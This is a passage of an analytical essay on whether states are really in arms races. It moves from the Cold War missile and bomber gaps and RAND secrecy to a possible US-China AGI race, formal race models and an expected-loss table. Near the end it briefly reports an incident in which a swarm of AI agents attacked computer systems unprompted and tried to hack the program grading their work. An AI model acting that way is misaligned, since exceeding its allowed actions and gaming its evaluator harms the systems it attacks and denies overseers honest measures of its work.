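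Belfield follows Ellsberg in thinking the speech did harm. Four days earlier Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and the speech, given during a Soviet Party Congress, looked like a deliberate humiliation. Belfield says the Soviets immediately responded with two nuclear tests, including the largest explosion ever, on 30 October. But they had already resumed testing by early September, and Cabell's memorandum had warned then that they might set off a much larger bomb than any before. Gilpatric's speech may well have angered Khrushchev, but it probably didn't cause the 30 October test.

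Correcting the mistake did not stop the American build-up. Eisenhower's outgoing administration had planned 540 Minuteman missiles, a newer ICBM that was cheaper to run, by mid-1964. By the autumn of 1961 McNamara was recommending 1,000, along with 656 Polaris missiles, by mid-1967, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*. In the same memorandum, he told Kennedy that the Soviet build-up appeared to be "deliberately paced, not a crash program".

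McNamara's stated reason was that the United States should be able to strike back at Soviet bases and missile sites, as well as threaten cities. He rejected a force large enough to disarm the Soviets in a first strike, partly because it might provoke an arms race. The Air Force wanted far more missiles than he did. Two White House offices tried to cut the missile programme and failed.

Ellsberg's explanation is less flattering. He recalled that McNamara privately thought about 400 missiles would be enough, but believed Congress would impeach the administration's leaders if they asked for fewer than 1,000. An adviser had also pointed out that missile spending could be increased if the economy weakened. Ellsberg was recalling private conversations decades later, and he overstated some of the intelligence estimates in the same interview. But a document from November 1961 supports his account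 of the politics. In *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, Taylor warned that many Americans seemed to believe that security required ever more missiles, and that changing their minds might take a major effort.

Ellsberg also repeats a story from Raymond Garthoff, an intelligence official who took part in a review of what the new estimates meant. The group asked whether the planned American forces were still adequate and decided that they were, but nobody asked whether there were too many.

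This weakens Belfield's first lesson, that people should make sure they are in a race. Good information arrived in 1961, reached the president and changed what officials said in public, but the missile plans grew. As with the atomic bomb in 1944, the people running the programme had found other reasons for it. Belfield himself remarked in the comments that the United States hadn't slowed down on ICBMs either. The information would probably have been more useful in 1957, when Eisenhower was still looking for savings.

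### RAND and the lesson on secrecy

Ellsberg described RAND's analysts as "driven men" who felt they were literally working to save the world. In his first summer he worked seventy-hour weeks reading secret studies. The lights stayed on all night because people came and went at all hours. Over lunch they talked about nothing but work. The pay was excellent, but he told his former Harvard adviser he would gladly have worked there for nothing. He and Alain Enthoven, the youngest members of their department, didn't join the generous pension scheme because neither expected to live long enough to collect.

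Belfield quotes these passages at length in *Are you really in a race?* and asks his readers whether any of it sounds familiar. He had heard people worried about AI make the same remarks about pensions and working for free, and he saw among them the same urgency, blunt arguments and shortage of women. At RAND, wives without clearances left the dinner table so that the men could discuss secrets.

The resemblance is uncomfortable, as Belfield intended, but it doesn't show that either group was wrong. People can be overworked, well paid and convinced of their own importance and still be right about the danger. RAND's more serious weakness was that it got its information from the Air Force, which it worked for and whose estimates were consistently the highest. Its analysts were clever and argued fiercely, but they had little chance of finding an error in numbers they all accepted.

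In April 1960 a working group with members from the three services, the CIA and the National Security Agency reported that the test range was the only operational Soviet ICBM site. British analysts, using much the same raw intelligence, also made more accurate ICBM estimates than the Americans. By June 1961 the Army and Navy estimates were almost right. Ellsberg's Air Force colleagues thought those services were keeping their estimates low to hold down the Air Force's missile budget, and he heard this described as "treasonous".

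Belfield says that officials sidelined this dissent. They did discount it, but they didn't hide it from one another. The Army and Navy view appears in footnotes to the June estimate, on the same pages as the agreed figures, and copies went to the White House. Readers of the estimate therefore had grounds to doubt the gap. But the Army and Navy had a motive to give low numbers, and the Air Force had a motive to give high ones, so each side could easily dismiss the other without looking at the evidence.

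Secrecy did more damage by dividing people who needed to talk. The satellite programme was classified above Top Secret, and only a handful of people at RAND had access to it. When Ellsberg heard the new figure, he couldn't tell his colleagues because he believed they would all lose their access if he did. Rotblat had left Los Alamos under a similar order to keep quiet.

Gilpatric publicly announced American superiority within weeks of the September estimate, so the public knew more than Belfield and Ruhl suggest. They wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that information on the true state of Soviet forces stayed secret for years, which is right about the exact number of missiles.

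The most original part of the lesson is about the appeal of secrets. Ellsberg wrote that his clearances had been his "undoing". He and his colleagues believed they knew more about the danger than the generals, Congress or even the president, and they looked down on Eisenhower, who doubted the missile gap, as a doddering old man who played golf. Access to classified estimates made them more confident in figures that rested on very little evidence. Belfield advises being careful when people demand secrecy, but Ellsberg's story suggests being at least as careful about pride in knowing secrets.

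### What the cases prove

Belfield describes two more mistaken races. The first is the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s. American estimates from 1954 to 1957 credited the Soviets with hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built its own fleet up to more than 2,500. Belfield says the Soviets had only 30 M-4 bombers in 1956, built only 93 in total, and couldn't reach the continental United States with them.

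These numbers exaggerate the mismatch because they cover the whole American fleet but only one type of Soviet aircraft. The June 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at about 150 heavy bombers and tankers, of two types, and about 1,000 medium ones. Most American bombers were also medium. The analysts thought the Soviets could put about 200 bombers over North America in a first attack. Still, the United States had 555 heavy B-52s by then, so Belfield is right that the feared Soviet lead never appeared.

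The second example is the Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s. Soviet leaders believed that the Americans were ahead and would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Belfield says this was partly why they broke the treaty themselves and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. President Nixon had announced the end of the American programme in 1969. The example is valuable because the mistaken side was not the United States, and because Nixon's public renunciation did not convince a rival that expected a lie.

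He also names cases that point the other way. The Soviets, for example, built an atomic bomb sooner than the Americans expected. He suggests that states may have judged one another correctly in the battleship race before the First World War.

Stefan objected that these contrary cases appear in the middle of the essay but don't affect its conclusions. He thought Belfield should survey all the relevant cases and see whether states usually overestimate their rivals. Belfield conceded that he hadn't defined what counts as a case and that critics could accuse him of picking cases by their outcome.

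Belfield's defence that he was only telling a cautionary tale is fair, but a warning is more useful to someone who knows how often it applies. An expert deciding whether to support a sprint needs to know how often people who were convinced that a rival was sprinting turned out to be wrong, which is a narrower question than the one Stefan asked. Cases in which nobody noticed a rival, like the Soviet bomb, don't count towards that frequency, though they do show the danger of too much scepticism.

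In 2022, Belfield called the wider question open and hoped someone would study it. He expected overestimates to be more common, because officials are cautious and because armed services and weapons makers get money from alarming forecasts.

An old dispute about American estimates of Soviet forces comes closest to an answer. Wohlstetter argued that US intelligence agencies consistently underestimated Soviet strength. An article in The New York Review of Books replied that the previous twenty years showed the reverse, and that the Soviet threat had very rarely turned out worse than the official worst case. Comparing outcomes with the worst case is a weak test, since a forecaster can pass it by making the worst case bad enough. The article's better point is that officials often treated the worst case as the likely one and then demanded weapons to meet it.

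A later example fits Belfield's pattern. In the 1970s some American analysts projected that the Soviets would have as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), and the resulting alarm over a "window of vulnerability" did much to drive the American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s. But this example adds less than an unrelated case would, because it, the bomber gap and the missile gap all involve American agencies judging the same secretive rival, often with the same armed services competing for money. The three cases are good evidence that those institutions tended to exaggerate the Soviet threat, but much weaker evidence about how other governments judge their rivals.

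## The case the essay warned about, an AGI race between the United States and China

Belfield advises people to make sure they are actually in a race, which requires evidence of what the other side is doing. When he wrote *Are you really in a race?* in 2022, the evidence pointed to a comfortable American lead. He cited the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, on American and allied dominance of the semiconductor supply chain and high-impact AI research. It had also found that over 85% of Chinese PhD students in the United States intended to stay, and that they generally did.

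In 2026 the United States has a large lead over China in computing power but a much smaller one in AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in a policy paper in May that democracies held a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese laboratories were "not far behind" in model intelligence. According to The Decoder, the paper cited an estimate that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, would reach 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026. Bauschard (2026) writes in *The Race to What?* that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China.

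The Huawei figure compares two chipmakers, so it understates what Chinese developers can use. They can buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence, and they have rented computing power in other countries. The US Commerce Department did not move to restrict such rentals until mid-November. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and wants tighter chip controls, so it has reason to stress both the size of the lead and the danger of losing it.

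These figures still rule out a gap like the one Americans feared in the 1950s. They don't show whether China has the one-in-ten chance of reaching AGI first that Belfield thought enough to set off a sprint. They don't show intentions either, because a laboratory can stay close behind the leaders by working efficiently and copying them, without a crash programme.

Some of Belfield's other signs have become harder to interpret. A company may stop publishing to protect a discovery from its competitors, so silence alone is poor evidence of a state project. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

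### A sprint without a government

Belfield's benchmark of 0.4% of GDP is now about $120 billion a year, as the American economy is about $30 trillion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta reported spending a total of more than $300 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. That is about 1% of GDP, not counting other companies' spending.

The comparison is loose because the four companies' spending includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, some of it is abroad, and most of the AI capacity serves paying customers, while the Manhattan Project had one purpose and no customers. But even if less than half of the money went towards more capable AI, that portion would still pass Belfield's benchmark. He pictured experts persuading a government to sprint, but companies have reached that scale of spending without a national project.

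The companies also have reasons to spend that don't depend on China. If American officials learned that China had no interest in AGI, the companies would still be competing with one another for customers. So a mistaken belief about China is more likely to keep people from slowing the sprint than to start it. On 8 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, rejected a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

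Technology executives had been making this argument for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. In it, Wang told Trump that America had to win "the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen argued against safety regulation by citing the danger of Chinese domination. Both men had money at stake, as the Air Force did when it forecast Soviet missiles, although that doesn't show that they were wrong.

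Belfield's advice that experts should hold on to their power has had a more hopeful test. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Unlike Rotblat, who left Los Alamos alone and under orders to keep quiet about his reasons, these employees acted together and in public, without having to resign. They asked for the means to slow down rather than an immediate halt, which may have made it easier for so many to sign.

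### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former colleague of Belfield's at Cambridge, disputes the premise of the race in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026). In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he says that the story of China racing for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The journalist Garrison Lovely made a similar charge in November 2024, in the forum post on "China hawks" that linked to Belfield's essay.

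Rendall and colleagues are more cautious, saying that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". They also don't see the secrecy and technology controls that went with the nuclear arms race. They add that Washington hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China.

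China's published policy fits their reading. Neither the national plan of 2017 nor the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 requires China to build AGI. The first set the ambitious goal of making China a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, but doesn't mention a dash for AGI. The second is mostly about getting factories, hospitals and government offices to use AI, and sets targets for how widely they adopt it.

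This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a government hiding a sprint would publish much the same documents. The Soviet Union, for example, signed a treaty against biological weapons while expanding its secret programme. Some Chinese companies also say openly that they want to go further. Alibaba's head said in September 2025 that the company's ultimate aim was superintelligence. American companies say the same, so these statements are better evidence of a commercial race in both countries than of a Chinese state project.

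In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. This recommendation is the closest thing yet to the new Einstein letter or Gaither Report that Belfield feared, and it is much bolder than the real Einstein letter.

That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued for a fierce American effort in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He also holds up Szilárd as an example, but draws the opposite lesson. He says Szilárd's great service was persuading Enrico Fermi in 1940 not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists had wrongly ruled graphite out and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner concludes that AI laboratories should guard their secrets far better.

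Belfield and Aschenbrenner describe different years and different choices. In 1940 nobody could rule out a German bomb, and keeping the graphite result secret had little downside and did not commit the United States to building anything. Someone can therefore accept Aschenbrenner's point about protecting dangerous knowledge and still reject a crash programme. Aschenbrenner's story also matters less if Germany never made the industrial effort a bomb required, because better reactor data would not have given it the factories.

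Aschenbrenner's main argument for a lead is that it improves safety. A country that is well ahead can "cash in" part of its lead by spending more time on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Rendall and colleagues reply that this argument assumes China would neither attack before the United States reached AGI nor refuse American terms afterwards. The argument also assumes that the American government would use the time for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

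Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since turned the idea into a proposal to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says progress has sped up drastically since the summer because AI is increasingly helping to build its successors. He wants every leading company to host outside evaluators, then companies in democracies to agree on limits, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He has committed Anthropic to hosting the evaluators.

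Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China. He believes a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", because projects linked to the Communist Party would take risks with alignment and, if nothing went wrong, could dominate democracies militarily. This is almost exactly the careless and dangerous opponent in Belfield's scenario. But Amodei isn't proposing a sprint, and his argument only requires China to continue at its present speed.

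Anthropic's own description of the lead raises a problem for the plan. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, but if Chinese models are not far behind, the lead may be too short to provide that time. The advantage in computing power might extend the lead. Otherwise, most of that time would have to come from an agreement with China, which he considers the hardest part.

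Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States can't simply stop, but complains that Amodei never explains what a lead consists of. A slightly better model isn't enough to produce drones, which also need factories, minerals, engineers and supply lines, and a country can be ahead in models but behind in robotics. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises the assumption behind Amodei's deadline, that the contest will be decided within two years, and notes that he had published a version of the same two-scenario argument in January 2025.

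### How believing in a race could start one

Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the American story of AI as a contest for global dominance takes hold. Suppose Chinese leaders regard AI mainly as a way to make their economy more productive, but then hear American officials describe it as such a contest and see them cut off China's access to the best chips. The Chinese leaders may reasonably conclude that the United States is seeking an irreversible advantage, and fund a crash programme of their own. American analysts would detect that programme and take it as proof that they had been right.

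A government afraid of losing the race could also attack or sabotage its rival. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act before their advantage became permanent by disrupting the American effort, attacking American interests or moving against Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

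In *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that rivals built nuclear weapons according to their own aims and resources more than in response to American numbers. China supports his case, since it kept a small nuclear force for decades while the United States and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of warheads. The missile gap doesn't clearly refute him. The Soviets built up in the 1960s after the Americans had, but in 1961 American analysts already expected them to want several hundred ICBMs.

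Chips are the closest current test. Bessent told CNBC in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). American controls probably strengthened that policy, but China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before they began. American talk of an AGI race could likewise speed up Chinese companies that would have kept building AI anyway.

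But the two governments have also taken steps toward cooperation. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed on a system for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

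Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Bessent, they agreed that AI should not be able to launch major military operations without human involvement. Before the meeting, he had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the contest for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement on military use, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. AsiaOne reports that the two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

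A warning channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and each side would learn something about how the other develops its models through joint work on testing. Neither measure would show a government whether its rival had begun a sprint. To find that out, the two governments would need some way to check how they use large amounts of computing power, and the Institute for Progress recommends using the dialogue to prepare such checks.

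### What it is worth to know

Belfield treats information about a rival as a way to avoid danger, but some formal models complicate this. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus caution wins. The winner's level of caution is the probability that its AI is safe.

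The teams mind losing to each other, and the model calls the strength of this feeling *enmity*. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. When two teams know each other's abilities, the one behind will cut its caution as long as it prefers a risky win to defeat. The leader has to cut its own caution far enough to stay in front, and settles on

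caution = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.5 allows full caution, but a lead of 0.1 allows caution of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down by the length of their lead follows the same logic.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger grew as teams learned more about their own and each other's abilities. Teams that don't know how close the race is can't cut their caution by exactly the amount needed to win. In a later model by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, knowing a rival's progress also increases the risk under some conditions.

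This doesn't refute Belfield, because the 2016 model assumes that everyone is racing, and he wanted people to find out whether anyone else was. Learning that a rival isn't sprinting removes a reason to hurry, but there may be more reason to hurry if a real competitor turns out to be one step behind. In practice the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate, because an intelligence agency that tracks Chinese data centres to see whether a sprint has begun will also learn how close China is.

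An example with invented numbers shows how much it can matter to know whether a rival is racing. Suppose a country would lose 100 if its rival won unopposed. Sprinting cuts that loss to 50, but adds 8 for the risk of an accident, whether or not the rival is racing. The country thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival is racing.

| What the country does | Chance that the rival races | Expected loss |
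|---|---|---|
| Doesn't sprint | 20% | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |
| Sprints | 20% | 0.2 × 50 + 8 = 18 |
| Finds out first, and sprints only if the rival is racing | 20% | 0.2 × (50 + 8) = 11.6 |
| Sprints, and this provokes the rival | 60% | 0.6 × 50 + 8 = 38 |

Compared with holding back, sprinting without knowing whether the rival is sprinting gains 2 on average, while finding out first gains 8.4. Belfield feared that people would start calling for a sprint at a 10% chance of a rival sprint. At that level, sprinting blindly would lose 13 on average, compared with 10 for holding back.

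Provocation affects the result more than anything else in the table. If sprinting raises the rival's chance of racing from 20% to 60%, the expected loss rises from 20 to 38. The case for sprinting already fails once that chance exceeds 24%. So even if Kroenig is right that rivals mostly follow their own plans, a modest reaction could make sprinting a mistake.

In this example, the danger found in the formal models would be a higher accident cost if the country learns that its rival really is racing and responds by cutting corners. Finding out first would still be the best choice unless that cost rose from 8 to more than 40. Other numbers could change the best choice, and a real government would have to guess all of them. It would also have to wait to find out whether its rival was racing, and the example leaves out what the rival might gain in the meantime.

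### When an accident can destroy the winner

One commenter on *Are you really in a race?* thought nuclear weapons were a poor comparison because AGI carries a risk of "existential blowback", meaning it could destroy the country that built it. The commenter considered biological weapons a better parallel and hoped the shared danger would give rivals common ground for openness and regulation. AGI is also much harder to build than a bomb, which leaves rivals more time to cooperate.

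An atomic bomb is dangerous to its owner mainly because others may build one too, but an AI system that pursues the wrong goals could harm everyone even if its makers had no competitors left. Recent events make this risk less speculative than it was in 2022. Amodei describes an incident this year in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but he worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

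In the example above, sprinting stops being worthwhile once the accident cost goes above 10, even if the rival doesn't react. Aschenbrenner and Amodei can answer that a careless rival might cause the same accident, so holding back doesn't make a country safe. That is a good reason to care how the rival builds AI, but sprinting is a doubtful remedy because it pressures both sides to neglect safety. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials in a race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

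Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing safety research instead. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. There is a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government could start sharing before it knew whether China was racing. It would have to choose carefully what to share, because a method that makes an AI system more reliable can also make it more useful to an army.
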